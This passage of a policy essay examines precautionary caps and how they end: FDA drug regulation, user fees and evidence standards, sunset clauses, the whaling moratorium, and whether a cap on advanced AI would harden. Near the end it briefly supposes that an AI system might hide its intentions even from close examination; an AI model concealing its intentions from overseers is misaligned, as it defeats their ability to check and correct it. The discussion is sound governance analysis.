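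He then used the prices and sales of new drugs to estimate what the missing drugs would have been worth to patients. After subtracting the money the law saved people from wasting on useless drugs, he put the net loss at $330 million to $400 million a year, comparable to a 5% to 10% tax on prescriptions.

New drug introductions did decline, but the cause is less certain than Peltzman suggests. They had already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed. Peltzman attributes that drop to market conditions, and his model predicts a recovery that never came. If introductions would not have recovered even without the law, then it prevented about 11 new drugs a year, not 25. The model uses 15 years of data, which is very little for predicting the next eight.

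His estimate of the cost is weaker still. He assumed that doctors and patients find out within four years whether a drug works. New drugs from before 1962 kept their share of the market over four years, so he concluded that hardly any had been useless. But doctors can keep prescribing a useless drug for decades if most patients recover without it. The FDA later reviewed more than 3,000 products it had approved before 1962 on safety alone, and judged about 1,000 ineffective.

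Peltzman checked his result against hospitals, which often chose drugs by committee and so should have been better judges than other buyers. In the first year, new drugs from 1960–62 made up 5.6% of hospitals' spending, against 14% for other buyers. After four years the hospitals' share had risen to 11.8%, close to everyone else's. He took this as a sign that the drugs worked and the hospitals had been slow to see it. The hospitals may also have been following prescribing habits outside, since the same doctors often prescribed in both places. The paper leaves out the amendments' effect on safety, so his "tax" is not a full account of what the law did for patients.

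A comparison with another country avoids some of these problems. In a 1972 study that Peltzman cites, the pharmacologist William Wardell counted new drugs in the United States and Britain. Americans got 113 new drugs for every 100 in Britain in 1960 and 1961, but only 52 from 1966 to 1971. That is a fall of 54% relative to Britain. Peltzman's model implies that the law cut the American flow by 66% in the same years. He argues that the British comparison understates the damage, because British firms also sold in America and may have abandoned some drugs because American approval cost too much. The difference between the two estimates could equally be due to drugs becoming harder to discover everywhere. Britain had also begun reviewing the safety of new drugs after thalidomide, so it wasn't an unregulated control.

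On this evidence, the 1962 law probably reduced the number of new drugs considerably. Whether patients were worse off depends on which drugs they missed. Practolol, a heart drug that British doctors began prescribing in 1970, damaged some patients' eyes and abdominal organs, and its maker withdrew it from general use a few years later. The FDA never approved it, so a simple count of the drugs that Britain had and America lacked would include it as a loss to Americans.

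### What caution prevents

Thalidomide is the best argument for a slow regulator, but it supports the 1962 law less well, because the FDA had already kept the drug off the American market under the old rules. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, received the application in September 1960 and kept asking the company for more data until the German manufacturer withdrew the drug in November 1961. Before the birth defects came to light, she must have seemed to the company to be delaying approval for no reason. But the old law did have a gap, because it let the applicant give thalidomide to American doctors for experimental use with little supervision.

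Drugs that pass modern review can also turn out to be dangerous. Of the 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010, 71 (about a third) later had a safety problem that led to a withdrawal, a new warning of the most prominent kind or a special FDA notice. Companies withdrew only three of the drugs.

It doesn't follow that the FDA should have spent longer on those applications. If a side effect strikes one patient in 10,000, a trial that gives the drug to 3,000 people has a 74% chance of finding no cases. When that happens, a longer review of the results wouldn't reveal the side effect. Monitoring patients after approval would find such problems sooner. The figure supports stricter review only where bigger or longer trials would have caught the danger.

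Strict review also builds trust. Doctors can prescribe a new drug without investigating it themselves, and a company with a good drug doesn't have to overcome suspicion created by other companies' bad ones. Peltzman recognised that the law could increase demand for new drugs in this way and looked for the effect. But he found that new drugs' average share of their part of the market a year after launch fell from 8.3% before the law to 3.9% after it. Sales are a narrow measure of trust, though. People's willingness to join trials or accept a vaccine may matter more, and he couldn't observe either.

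Caution may even protect future access to drugs. The public reaction to thalidomide led to a stricter law for every drug, and another disaster could do the same. A regulator who gives some weight to that risk has a reason for caution beyond avoiding blame.

### Patients, fees and deadlines

The politics changed in the 1980s because the victims of delay became visible. People with AIDS knew which experimental drugs they wanted, and they knew they might die before those drugs were approved. In October 1988, activists blocked the entrances to the FDA's headquarters. In 1992 the agency formally adopted accelerated approval, which lets companies sell a drug for a serious disease based on early signs of benefit, such as a laboratory measurement, and confirm the benefit afterwards.

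Also in 1992, Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, which it has to renew every five years. Companies pay the FDA a fee when they apply, and the agency uses the money to hire reviewers. In return, it promises to decide on most applications within a set time, now six to ten months for most new drugs. The median approval time for standard new drugs fell from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 in 2001.

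User fees made delays easier to blame on someone, because a missed deadline is a specific failure and the company that paid the fee will complain about it. Extra reviewers also shorten the wait without changing how much evidence a drug needs. In the invented example, the second trial leads to 6,400 deaths only because it takes two years, and a quicker review would prevent some of those deaths without approving more harmful drugs. Deadlines are riskier than extra reviewers. Drugs the FDA approved just before a deadline later had more safety problems than drugs it approved at other times, which suggests that reviewers sometimes hurried.

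Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, estimated whether the benefits of the faster reviews outweighed the harm. They used drug sales to value earlier access, and drugs withdrawn for safety reasons to estimate the harm. Faster access was worth $14 billion to $31 billion to patients and companies together, equivalent to 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. The harm was at most 56,000 years of life, which they called an extreme upper bound because they had attributed every withdrawal to user fees and assumed that nobody benefited from the withdrawn drugs. In a later summary, Philipson and Sun put the gain at $18 billion to $31 billion and the cost of reduced safety at no more than $16.6 billion.

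That upper bound is almost certainly too low, because it undercounts deaths from one drug, Vioxx. Merck sold this arthritis painkiller from 1999 until 2004, when it withdrew the drug because it raised the risk of heart attacks. Philipson and his co-authors counted 1,349 deaths from Vioxx, using reports that patients, doctors and companies had sent to the FDA. But most side effects go unreported, and people have little reason to suspect a painkiller when an elderly patient has a heart attack. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and his colleagues instead compared the medical records of Californian patients who took Vioxx with those of patients on similar drugs. They estimated that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 cases of serious heart disease nationwide. If 44% of those were fatal, as Graham assumed, Vioxx killed about 39,000 to 62,000 people. At 16.2 years of life lost per death, the figure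 Philipson's team used, the total is between 630,000 and one million years, far more than the gain from faster review.

Another FDA official dismissed Graham's estimate of the deaths as the product of a mathematical model, but an estimate from medical records is still better than a count of voluntary reports. It is harder to decide how many of the deaths to blame on user fees, because the danger became clear from trials that finished after approval, and a slower review might have let Vioxx through as well. User fees would have done more harm than good if they were responsible for at least a seventh to a half of the Vioxx deaths, depending on which estimates are right. Nobody knows the true share, so it is uncertain whether user fees have been good for patients overall.

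Wrongful approvals can also have victims who are hard to identify, as Vioxx shows. While the drug was on sale, nobody could tell which heart attacks it had caused. After Merck withdrew it, anyone who had taken it and then had a heart attack could suspect the drug. In 2007 the company agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle lawsuits, whereas no comparable group can sue over a drug that was approved too late.

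Patients have since gained a more regular role. When Congress renewed user fees in 2012, the FDA agreed to hold 24 meetings with patients, each about a particular condition. The official who runs the programme told BioSpace, in *FDA’s new rare disease framework aims to leverage patient voices*, that trials often measured outcomes that didn't matter to patients and excluded too many people. The meetings give the FDA some idea of the risks patients would accept, though those who attend may be more willing than most patients to try something new.

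### Matching the evidence to the disease

A regulator could ask for less evidence when a disease is worse. Drug trials normally use a standard under which a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of appearing to work. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) calculated what that chance should be for each of 25 major causes of death to minimize total harm to patients.

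Their method needs a cost for each error. They measured the cost of refusing a good drug by the severity of the disease, on a scale from 0 for no loss of health to 1 for death:

severity = (deaths + years lived with disability) ÷ (deaths + people living with the disease)

The formula gives more weight to worse disability. The paper sets the harm from approving a useless drug with side effects at 0.07 for every disease, based on American data on harm from medical treatment. It also assumes that half of all drugs entering a trial work, and counts the harm a longer trial does to everyone waiting for the result. The figures below come from an earlier version by Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015).

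| Disease | Severity | Best chance of passing a useless drug | Patients in each trial group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 1,027 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 1,300 |
| Ischaemic heart disease | 0.12 | 3.3% | 2,028 |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% | 2,387 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 2,414 |

For pancreatic cancer, refusing a good drug does about ten times as much harm as approving a useless one (0.71 against 0.07), the reverse of the official's weights in the invented example. With those weights, it is worth approving more than a quarter of useless drugs to avoid missing a good one. In the published version, Isakov and colleagues put this share at 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer. Prostate cancer kills many people, but most men who have it live with it for years, so the side effects of a useless drug matter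 more.

In the earlier version's full list, the usual 2.5% threshold is too strict for 20 of the 25 diseases and too lax for five. The list doesn't show how often the FDA is too strict overall, because it contains only leading causes of premature death. Many drugs treat much milder conditions, for which the same method would require stronger evidence.

The numbers depend on generous assumptions, including that half of the drugs tested work. If the FDA announced that it would approve a quarter of useless drugs for pancreatic cancer, companies would have more reason to test unpromising ones, and that share would fall. The model also leaves out the money patients would spend on useless drugs. But its main conclusion still holds, because no single standard of evidence can suit both a disease that kills within months and one that people live with for decades.

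### The FDA in 2025 and 2026

Marty Makary, the first FDA commissioner of President Trump's second term, took office in April 2025 and promised faster approvals. He told staff to use AI and offered one-month reviews for drugs that served "national interests", according to The Independent's *FDA will drop two-study requirement for new drug approvals* (2026). In November 2025 he introduced a "plausible mechanism" pathway for diseases so rare that a randomised trial isn't feasible.

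The biggest change to the standard of evidence came in February 2026. The 1962 law required "adequate and well-controlled investigations", and for decades the FDA took this to mean at least two trials. Makary and Vinay Prasad, who led the FDA centre that regulates vaccines, announced that one trial would now be the default. BioSpace's *It's Official* (2026) reports that companies must still provide supporting evidence, such as laboratory data showing how the drug works or results from related drugs. Makary and Prasad argued that a second trial, which can cost $30 million to $150 million, is no protection if both trials have the same flaws.

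If each trial has a 2.5% chance (1 in 40) of passing a useless drug, two independent trials will both pass it about 1 time in 1,600. Isakov and his co-authors' method suggests accepting about 1 in 80 for diabetes or prostate cancer drugs. By that measure, the old two-trial rule was about twenty times too strict for diseases like these, and a single trial is about half as strict as it should be. The supporting evidence might make up the difference if the FDA is demanding enough about it.

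The new default will matter most for common diseases. About 60% of first-of-a-kind drugs approved in the previous five years had already needed only one study. Janet Woodcock, who ran the FDA's drug centre for more than 20 years, told The Independent that little would change for cancers and rare diseases. So the FDA had already relaxed its standard where the case for it was strongest. Steven Grossman, a regulatory consultant, asked BioSpace what was wrong with the existing flexibility, and said he had worked on drugs that did very well in a first study and less well in a second.

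The agency did not relax its standards for everything. In the same month it refused to review Moderna's new flu vaccine because the company had compared it with a vaccine that the FDA did not consider the best available for the people in the trial. A week later it agreed to a review if Moderna ran another study in older adults after approval, according to European Pharmaceutical Review's *FDA policy sets new clinical trial requirements for drug approvals*. There is a reasonable argument for caution with vaccines, since most people who receive them are healthy. But Moderna says the FDA had agreed to the comparison before the trial began, and a company can't plan a trial around a standard that changes after the results are known.

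According to BioSpace's *FDA's latest rare disease framework seeks to prioritize consistency in flexibility*, the FDA began work in October 2026 on a separate framework for rare diseases, only about 5% of which have an approved treatment. The agency wants to judge each drug by the evidence that companies can realistically collect from a small number of patients, and to involve them before trials begin. BioSpace quotes an anonymous commenter who asked the FDA to give patients and families "a formal voice on acceptable risk". The framework is still at an early stage, with public comments due by 11 December 2026, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Feedback On Rare Disease Drug Development* (2026). Congress could write parts of it into law when it renews user fees in 2027.

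It is unclear how long these changes will last. Makary and Prasad announced the one-trial default in a medical journal rather than in an official policy document, so a new commissioner could abandon it fairly easily. Makary resigned in 2026, and the White House withdrew a nominee for the job in November. Sara Brenner then became acting commissioner, the third person to lead the agency that year, as Gardner reports in *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as 'acting' commissioner* (2026).

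The FDA is also short of staff, with more than 1,000 open jobs in November 2026 after a mass departure the year before, according to *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (Bilodeau, 2026). User fees had shortened reviews largely by paying for more reviewers. With too few reviewers, good drugs could reach patients later even though the FDA now asks for fewer trials.

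## Sunset clauses and other ways to end a cap

The law that lets the FDA charge user fees has a sunset clause, a provision that makes it expire every five years unless Congress renews it. Gersen (2007) points out in *Temporary Legislation* that a law with such a clause differs from a permanent law only in what happens if legislators do nothing. They can renew a temporary law or repeal a permanent one, so either could last for any length of time.

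The difference matters because passing a bill is hard, and a sunset clause shifts that task from the people who want the cap ended to the people who want it kept. In the United States a bill needs a majority in the House, usually 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, and the president's signature. Suppose 55 senators want to lift a cap and 45 want to keep it. Without a sunset clause, the cap stays because its opponents are five votes short of 60. If there is a sunset clause, the cap expires unless its supporters find 15 more votes.

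A sunset clause doesn't shift the burden of proof to those who want to keep a rule. Legislators can renew the rule without new evidence, as they have done many times with the Swiss ban on genetically modified crops and the Dickey-Wicker amendment.

### Five exit rules

In the table below, "supporters" are people who want to keep the cap and "opponents" are people who want to end it.

| Exit rule | Who must act | By what vote | On what evidence | In a deadlock |
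|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunset clause | Supporters | The usual vote for a law | None, unless the clause requires some | Cap ends |
| Review clause | Reviewers, then opponents | The usual vote to change the rule | A report on how the cap has worked | Cap stays |
| Stated condition | Whoever can meet the condition, and whoever certifies it | Often none, because an agency decides | Proof that the condition holds | Cap stays |
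| Renewal by a growing majority | Supporters, with more votes each time | For example 50%, then 60%, then 70% | None, but supporters have to win over former opponents | Cap ends |
| Stepwise relaxation on a timetable | Supporters, if they want to stop the next step | The usual vote to change the timetable | Experience from the last step | Next step goes ahead |

A review clause is the easiest of these to adopt and the weakest, because a report can't change the rule by itself.

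A stated condition ties the cap to evidence, but fails if the people who could meet it have no reason to, as with California's wait for a waste site. Drafters can avoid this by making evidence a condition for keeping the cap instead of for lifting it. Under Eisenhower's 1958 offer, for example, the suspension of nuclear tests would have ended unless there was evidence that inspections were working.

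The idea of requiring a larger majority for each renewal comes from proposals about emergency powers. In 2004 the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman suggested that a legislature should need 60% of votes to extend an emergency for a second period, then 70%, then 80%. South Africa's constitution has a milder version, which requires 60% for every extension after the first. A rule like Ackerman's would end a cap that was losing support, but at 80% it would also let 21 legislators out of 100 end a cap that was still needed. The rule would have to be in a constitution or a treaty, since a later legislature could usually repeal it if it were in an ordinary law.

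Relaxing a cap in steps makes a later deadlock less harmful, because part of the cap has already been lifted. The NIH relaxed its rules on recombinant DNA this way, although officials had to approve each step. The method works badly if the danger appears all at once, because safe experience with one step is then little evidence about the next.

### The arithmetic of renewal

The table below compares two five-year rules with a rule that has no expiry date and a 2% chance of repeal each year.

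| Rule | Still in force at year 10 | Still in force at year 25 | Average life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expires every 5 years, renewed 80% of the time | 64% | 33% | 25 years |
| Expires every 5 years, renewed 95% of the time | 90% | 77% | 100 years |
| No expiry date, 2% chance of repeal each year | 82% | 60% | 50 years |

A five-year rule comes up for renewal five times by year 25. If each renewal has an 80% chance of passing, the rule survives all five with probability 0.8⁵, or 0.33. At 95%, the probability is 0.77. A rule with no expiry date and a 2% chance of repeal each year survives 25 years with probability 0.98²⁵, or 0.60. If legislators renew by habit, a rule with a sunset clause can therefore be more likely to last than a rule without one. The two are equally likely to survive when each renewal has about a 90% chance of passing.

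This comparison assumes that nobody repeals a five-year rule between renewals. Gersen gives a reason to expect this, at least for short terms. Opponents would waste their effort repealing a law in its second year if it might lapse in its third, and he found few examples of early repeal. But if rules with expiry dates still faced the 2% annual chance of repeal, even the rule with 95% renewals would have only a 47% chance of reaching year 25. So an expiry date makes a rule last longer only if it discourages campaigns for repeal.

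The average renewal rate can mislead here too. Suppose half of all temporary rules have a 65% chance of renewal at each vote and the other half have a 95% chance. The average is still 80%, but 44% of the rules survive to year 25, instead of the 33% that would survive if every rule had an 80% chance. Nearly nine in ten of the survivors come from the half with stronger support, so a cap that has already passed several renewals will probably pass the next.

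Supporters of a temporary cap also need it to last as long as the danger lasts. If the danger disappears in year 12, the renewals in years 5 and 10 are justified, but any later ones are not.

| Rule | Chance that the cap lasts until the danger ends | If it does, chance that it is still in force at year 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Renewed 80% of the time, whatever the evidence | 64% | 51% |
| Renewed 95% of the time before year 12 and 50% afterwards | 90% | 12.5% |
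| No expiry date, 2% chance of repeal each year | 78% | 77% |

The second rule is better on both counts because its renewals depend on whether the danger remains. A clause that only makes renewal less likely would end both unnecessary and necessary caps sooner.

### Gersen's case for temporary laws

Gersen's best argument for temporary laws concerns newly discovered risks. After a frightening event, people tend to overestimate the chance of another, and politicians feel they have to act. A temporary law lets them act without committing for long. By the time it expires, the fear may have faded and researchers may know more. He therefore thinks legislators should make laws about new risks temporary unless they have a reason not to.

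He compares this to investors funding a young company in stages, so that its founders have to show progress before they get more money. Lobbyists who know they will need legislators again in three years should likewise be more honest, because legislators can punish them for misleading claims.

Gersen finds no general reason to expect temporary laws to take legislators more work overall than permanent ones. A common complaint is that temporary laws waste time because they have to be passed repeatedly, but he argues that they may be easier to pass in the first place and that permanent laws take effort to defend against repeal. A sunset clause does shift work to later legislators, and it partly determines what they discuss. The 1992 research he cites found that expiring laws significantly restricted the agendas of about 56% of committee chairs in Congress.

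Temporary laws are less useful as experiments on how companies behave. A company may hurry to use a tax break before it ends, or put off expensive changes in the hope that a regulation will lapse. Either response would mislead legislators about what a permanent law would do. Gersen expects temporary laws to work better when they leave time for outside research, as a cap meant to give safety researchers more time would.

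Gersen's evidence that legislators use the new information is mixed. Despite extensive evidence that a tax credit for hiring disadvantaged workers hardly changed whom employers hired, Congress extended it and later made it permanent. But Congress let a tax break for employer-provided legal services expire in 1992. Gersen also studied the three-year terrorism insurance programme that Congress created in 2002, after insurers argued that nobody could price the risk of another attack. The industry had spent years asking for similar help with earthquakes and hurricanes, but this received little attention in the hearings. Gersen calls this something of an embarrassment for the idea that repeated dealings keep lobbyists honest. Congress made the programme less generous in 2005 but has kept renewing it, and in 2019 extended it to the end of 2027.

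Gersen concludes that Congress neither renews temporary laws automatically nor usually lets them lapse. He relies on examples because nobody had made a comprehensive study, so his findings don't include a renewal rate that could be used in the arithmetic above.

### What critics of expiry dates say

*Lasting Legislation* (Kysar, 2011) argues that most laws should have no expiry date. Its main evidence is the US tax code, where fewer than two dozen provisions were due to expire in the early 1990s, compared with 69 in 2010 alone.

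Kysar thinks legislators like expiring tax breaks because each deadline brings lobbyists back with campaign contributions. When a staff member asked why Congress didn't make the provisions permanent, one member replied, "Why, I'd lose all my friends!" Lobbyists benefit too, because a client whose tax break is always about to expire has to keep paying them. Repeated contact might make lobbyists more honest, as Gersen hopes, but Kysar thinks it could also make legislators more attentive to lobbyists than to the public.

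Expiry dates can also help bad laws pass. Kysar describes how this works with a budget limit. Suppose Congress can approve tax cuts costing at most $10 billion over ten years, and some members want a cut costing $2 billion a year. A permanent cut would cost $20 billion over that period and break the limit. A five-year cut costs exactly $10 billion and passes. When it is about to expire, officials change their forecast to assume that the cut will continue, so renewing it appears to cost nothing. Congress has then approved ten years of tax cuts while counting the cost of only five. The same could happen with a cap if legislators who would have rejected a permanent one accept a temporary one and then treat each renewal as routine.

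A third complaint is that expiry dates make it hard for companies and public bodies to plan. With a cap, this can be useful. If the pump maker in the earlier example were sure that the cap would end after one year, switching to the substitute would earn it $19 million over two years, against $20 million from pumps. It would keep making pumps and have no reason to lobby for renewal. It switches only because it can pay an official to renew the cap. An expiry date keeps companies from depending on a cap only if they believe the cap will end on that date.

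Temporary programmes can create such dependence. An abstract on TaxProf Blog (2020) describes a public subsidy that began as a local fix for a temporary problem and grew until it was very difficult to repeal.

Kysar also doubts that people always overreact to new risks. She says they may underreact when the harm is far in the future or when avoiding it requires an immediate sacrifice, as with climate change. In that case an expiry date would threaten a law that was already too weak. She adds that Congress can repeal a permanent law when the facts change. It wrote a ban on visitors and immigrants with HIV into law in 1993 and removed it from the law in 2008, after scientists had agreed that such travel posed no health risk. This example supports her less than it seems to, because the health department had proposed dropping the ban in 1991, 17 years before the repeal.

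Expiry dates are less disputed for a cap on a new technology than for taxes. Kysar acknowledges that the case against them is weaker for emergencies and experiments. Fagan and Faure (2011) reply in *The Role of Lawmakers, Lobbyists, and Scholars in the Normative Evaluation* that her argument is persuasive for tax law but she applies it too widely.

### American laws with expiry dates

In 1994 Congress banned the manufacture and sale of many semi-automatic rifles and of large ammunition magazines for ten years. The House voted to repeal the ban in 1996, but the Senate never took up the bill, so the ban stayed. In March 2004 the Senate voted 52 to 47 to attach an extension to a bill that would have protected gun makers from lawsuits. The amended bill then failed, the House never voted on an extension, and the ban expired in September. Because a majority in one chamber was not enough either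 to repeal the ban or to extend it, the expiry date almost certainly decided the outcome.

It is less clear that evidence led Congress to let the assault weapons ban lapse. A 2004 study for the Justice Department predicted that renewing the ban would have a small effect on gun violence at best, which could have been a reason not to renew it. But a news report that Gersen cites attributes the failure to renew it to lobbying by the National Rifle Association and election-year politics. After the lapse, opponents only had to block a new ban, and Congress has not passed one.

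Congress passed the Patriot Act six weeks after the attacks of September 2001 and set 16 of its new surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005. In March 2006, after a short extension and an intense debate, it made 14 of them permanent. The other two, and a third power from 2004, kept expiry dates. In 2013 Edward Snowden revealed that the government was using one of these three powers to collect the phone records of most Americans. The three powers lapsed for a day in 2015. Congress then restored them until 2019 but ended the mass collection of phone records. After another short extension, they expired in March 2020 because the House and Senate passed different renewal bills and never agreed on one.

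The three powers that kept an expiry date were the ones Congress had to reconsider after Snowden's revelations. *The Critical Nature of Sunset Provisions in National Security Legislation* (Lauenroth, 2025) defends expiry dates as a way for Congress to regain power over the president on national security. But Congress removed most of the expiry dates when they first came due, and a supporter of a temporary cap would fear the same outcome.

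Congress has renewed the drug user-fee law six times, from 1997 to 2022, and has never let it lapse. A lapse would leave the FDA unable to pay many of its reviewers, which neither drug companies nor patients want. Each renewal has been a chance to revise the law. In 2012, for example, the FDA agreed to hold meetings with patients. A deadline can therefore lead to regular revision even when nobody seriously considers letting the law expire.

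States have used expiry dates to control their own agencies. Colorado passed the first general sunset law in 1976, and about half the states followed, according to Gersen. Many soon lost interest because the reviews took a lot of work and seemed to achieve little. Gersen quotes the judge Guido Calabresi, who complained in 1982 that the laws had removed only trivial regulations, which legislators would probably have repealed anyway.

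Texas kept its sunset system, under which a commission made up mostly of legislators has reviewed state agencies since 1977, usually every twelve years. The commission recommends whether to keep, change, merge or abolish each agency, and an agency closes unless the legislature passes a bill to continue it. Texas has abolished roughly 40 agencies and merged or transferred about 50 more. The process can therefore end agencies, though many of these were small boards with few defenders. Most reviews end with the agency continuing in a changed form. The Mercatus Center's *Sunset Legislation in the States* describes the reviews, in its summary of research, as a bargaining tool, because the threat of closure gives the legislature influence over agencies that the governor would otherwise control.

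Legislators can also use the threat of expiry against each other. In 2017 a bill to continue the Texas Medical Board, which licenses doctors, failed at the end of the regular session during a dispute over unrelated bills, including one about which public toilets transgender people could use. Almost nobody wanted to abolish the board. The governor had to call a special session, where legislators extended the board.

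### The whaling moratorium

The International Whaling Commission (IWC), a body of member governments, sets catch limits under a 1946 treaty. In 1982 its members voted 25 to 7, with five abstentions, to reduce all commercial limits to zero from the 1985–86 season. The text required the IWC to assess the effect on whale stocks by 1990 and consider setting other limits (reproduced in California Coastal Commission, 2010). This was a review clause, because the limits would stay at zero unless members voted to change them.

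The treaty text in Overheid.nl's *Verdrag tot regeling van de walvisvangst* (1946) requires three quarters of the votes cast to change whaling catch limits. The moratorium passed with 25 votes, one more than the 24 it needed.

For the review, the IWC's scientists developed a cautious method for calculating how many whales people could safely catch. When the IWC declined to adopt it in 1993, the chairman of the scientific committee resigned in protest. The IWC accepted the method a year later, but, as in Switzerland, politicians raised a new question after scientists had answered the original one. The IWC decided not to use the method until members had also agreed on inspections, which they never did.

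In 2006 members voted 33 to 32 for a resolution that called the moratorium no longer necessary. Resolutions can't change catch limits, and they need only a simple majority, according to IISD, a research institute that reports on environmental negotiations. Lifting the moratorium required three-quarters of the votes, or 49 of the 65 cast. That rule probably kept the moratorium in place that year, though some members might have voted differently if the result had been binding.

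In 2018 Japan proposed a package that would have allowed some commercial whaling, and it lost by 41 votes to 27. Japan also wanted to replace the three-quarters rule with a simple majority, according to the Animal Welfare Institute's *2018* (2018), but the package would have failed under that rule too. The three-quarters rule also blocked opponents of whaling, whose proposal for a sanctuary in the South Atlantic failed with 39 votes to 25, or 61%, IISD reports.

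Neither side could therefore have changed the rules in 2018. If there had been no moratorium, a clear majority would have voted for one, but the proposal probably would have failed under the IWC's rules. This complicates the test of whether decision-makers would adopt a cap again.

The drafters could have used a sunset clause instead. In 1979 the International Whaling Commission had banned commercial whaling in the Indian Ocean for ten years, with a review after five, according to its *Amendments To The Schedule To The International Convention*. Members extended that ban in 1989 and made it indefinite in 1992. Whether a ban expires or continues by default matters much more under a three-quarters rule than under a simple majority.

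| Votes needed to act | Support that keeps a cap with no expiry date | Support that keeps a cap with an expiry date |
|---|---|---|
| More than half | Half | More than half |
| 60% | More than 40% | 60% |
| Three quarters | More than a quarter | Three quarters |

A rule that members can't change may also drive some of them out. Japan left the IWC in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters the next day. Norway had already resumed commercial whaling in 1993, but it wasn't bound by the moratorium because it had formally objected.

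### Features that appear to matter

The designers of a cap need to choose the voting rule and the outcome of a deadlock together. If ending the cap takes three quarters of the votes, a small minority can preserve it for decades. If the cap instead expires unless three quarters vote to renew it, a similar minority can end it, which could be worse if the danger remains. A simple majority rule gives neither minority that power, although an international agreement may need a higher threshold to persuade governments to join.

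*The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* argues that renewal depends less on the temporary law than on the permanent policy that would return if it lapsed. Congress always renews user fees because the alternative is an FDA with too few reviewers, whereas many members could accept a return to the gun laws of 1993. If no regulation would replace an expired cap, cautious legislators may renew it even when they think it is much too strict. They could judge it more freely on its merits if a milder rule, such as case-by-case review, would replace it.

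Renewal should also have its own vote, so that it doesn't depend on a spending bill, as with the Dickey-Wicker amendment, or on an unrelated dispute about bathrooms, as with the Texas Medical Board. In 1979, Senator Edward Kennedy proposed a way to force a vote. Under his bill, which never became law, the president would have sent Congress recommendations on groups of agencies. If the committees did nothing for a year, the proposals would have gone straight to the full House and Senate. A cap could use the same procedure, with an independent report on the danger in place of the president's recommendations. Legislators could still ignore the report, but they would have to vote on renewal.

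An expiry date is little protection if legislators can delete it at the first renewal, as Congress did with 14 powers in the Patriot Act. An ordinary law can't stop them from doing this, but a treaty could, by requiring a larger majority to remove the expiry date than to renew the cap for another term.

The length of each term is harder to choose. Gersen expects people to treat a ten-year law as permanent in its early years, which would give companies time to build a business around it. A very short term may expire before researchers have learned anything, leaving legislators to vote on the same evidence as before. Kysar doubts that legislators can pick the right date in advance. They could at least set it shortly after the main research results are due, and fund that research when they adopt the cap.

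Even a well-timed expiry may not restore what the cap suppressed. *After the sunset* argues that a temporary law can keep influencing people's behaviour after it expires. That would make it even harder to win back investors and specialists.

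## Whether a cap on AI would harden in the same way

Exit rules matter only if a cap on AI would last long enough to need them. Some writers expect governments to keep extending a temporary cap until it becomes permanent, and others expect rival countries or companies to break it first. No government has adopted such a cap, so both sides base their arguments on other technologies and on what is unusual about AI.

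### What Barnett's estimate covers

Barnett counts the moratoria on human cloning and on editing genes that children inherit among those that governments turned into indefinite bans. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, he describes three ways an indefinite pause on AI could come about. Governments could ban AI openly, as they have banned cloning. They could adopt a temporary pause and extend it, as he thinks happened with the German nuclear moratorium. Or they could leave AI legal but regulate it so strictly that nobody could build it, as he thinks happened to American nuclear power.

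His estimate of 10% to 50% is for a ten-year delay compared with a world where developers were left alone. The restrictions must have no fixed, predictable end date, but they need not last forever. He defines advanced AI as a system that can do nearly all human intellectual work for less than $25 an hour. A cap at human level would allow many such systems, so his estimate is about a stricter limit than the one discussed here.

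Barnett's estimate is a personal judgement, not a rate measured by counting moratoria. It includes bans that nobody ever promised to lift, so it is not the chance that a temporary cap would harden. Suppose the true figure is 30%, and a third of that (10%) comes from temporary caps that governments keep extending. A temporary cap would then have a one in two chance of hardening if the chance that governments adopt one is 20%, but only a one in six chance if it is 60%, and Barnett's estimate is compatible with both.

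### Safety that nobody can prove

Barnett expects governments to extend a pause by default because nobody knows how to prove that an AI system is safe. A system might hide its intentions even from people who examine it closely. He doubts that developers could prove within decades that their systems were not doing this, without a breakthrough in understanding how AI models work inside. A cap that required such proof would resemble a rule that stays until someone shows that low doses of radiation are harmless.

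But governments don't usually require proof of safety. The FDA approves drugs based on trials that leave some doubt, and the 2014 pause on gain-of-function research ended once officials had written a review policy. Another participant in the debate replied to Barnett that experts could use a pause to identify kinds of AI that are safe in particular situations, and allow those. So the difficulty of proving safety makes a cap permanent only if its drafters demand certainty. Even under a looser standard, though, officials could keep asking for one more test, as drug reviewers do.

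### The compute overhang

A cap on training AI doesn't stop engineers from making better chips. The computing power that accumulates in the meantime is called a compute overhang, and developers could use all of it at once when the cap ended. *Pause For Thought* explains why this worries people who would otherwise support a pause. Gradual progress lets researchers find faults in fairly simple systems before they build stronger ones, but after a sudden jump they would face a system far more advanced than any they had studied.

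The table below shows how much more computing a fixed budget would buy after a cap, counting better training methods as extra computing. It assumes that the price of computing halves every two and a half years, in line with the long-run trend Barnett cites. He also cites an estimate that better methods in computer vision halved the computing needed for a given result about every nine months. A cap would probably slow this progress, so the third column assumes a quarter of that pace.

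| Years under the cap | Cheaper chips only | Plus better methods, at a quarter of the pace | Plus better methods, at full pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 times | 13 times | 400 times |
| 10 | 16 times | 160 times | 170,000 times |
| 20 | 260 times | 26,000 times | 27 billion times |

The last figure is unlikely to be accurate, since trends like these rarely continue for so long. But even the smallest figures amount to a large jump. Barnett argues that people would see the jump coming and hesitate to lift the pause, and that each extension would make the jump bigger.

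None of the historical caps worked like this. California's ban on new reactors did not make reactors more dangerous, but a cap on AI could create a new reason to keep it. After twenty years, researchers might have solved the problem that prompted the cap, and a legislature might still sensibly refuse to lift it because of the overhang. Asking whether the legislature would adopt the cap again would not reveal that the original reason had gone, because the legislature would still adopt it.

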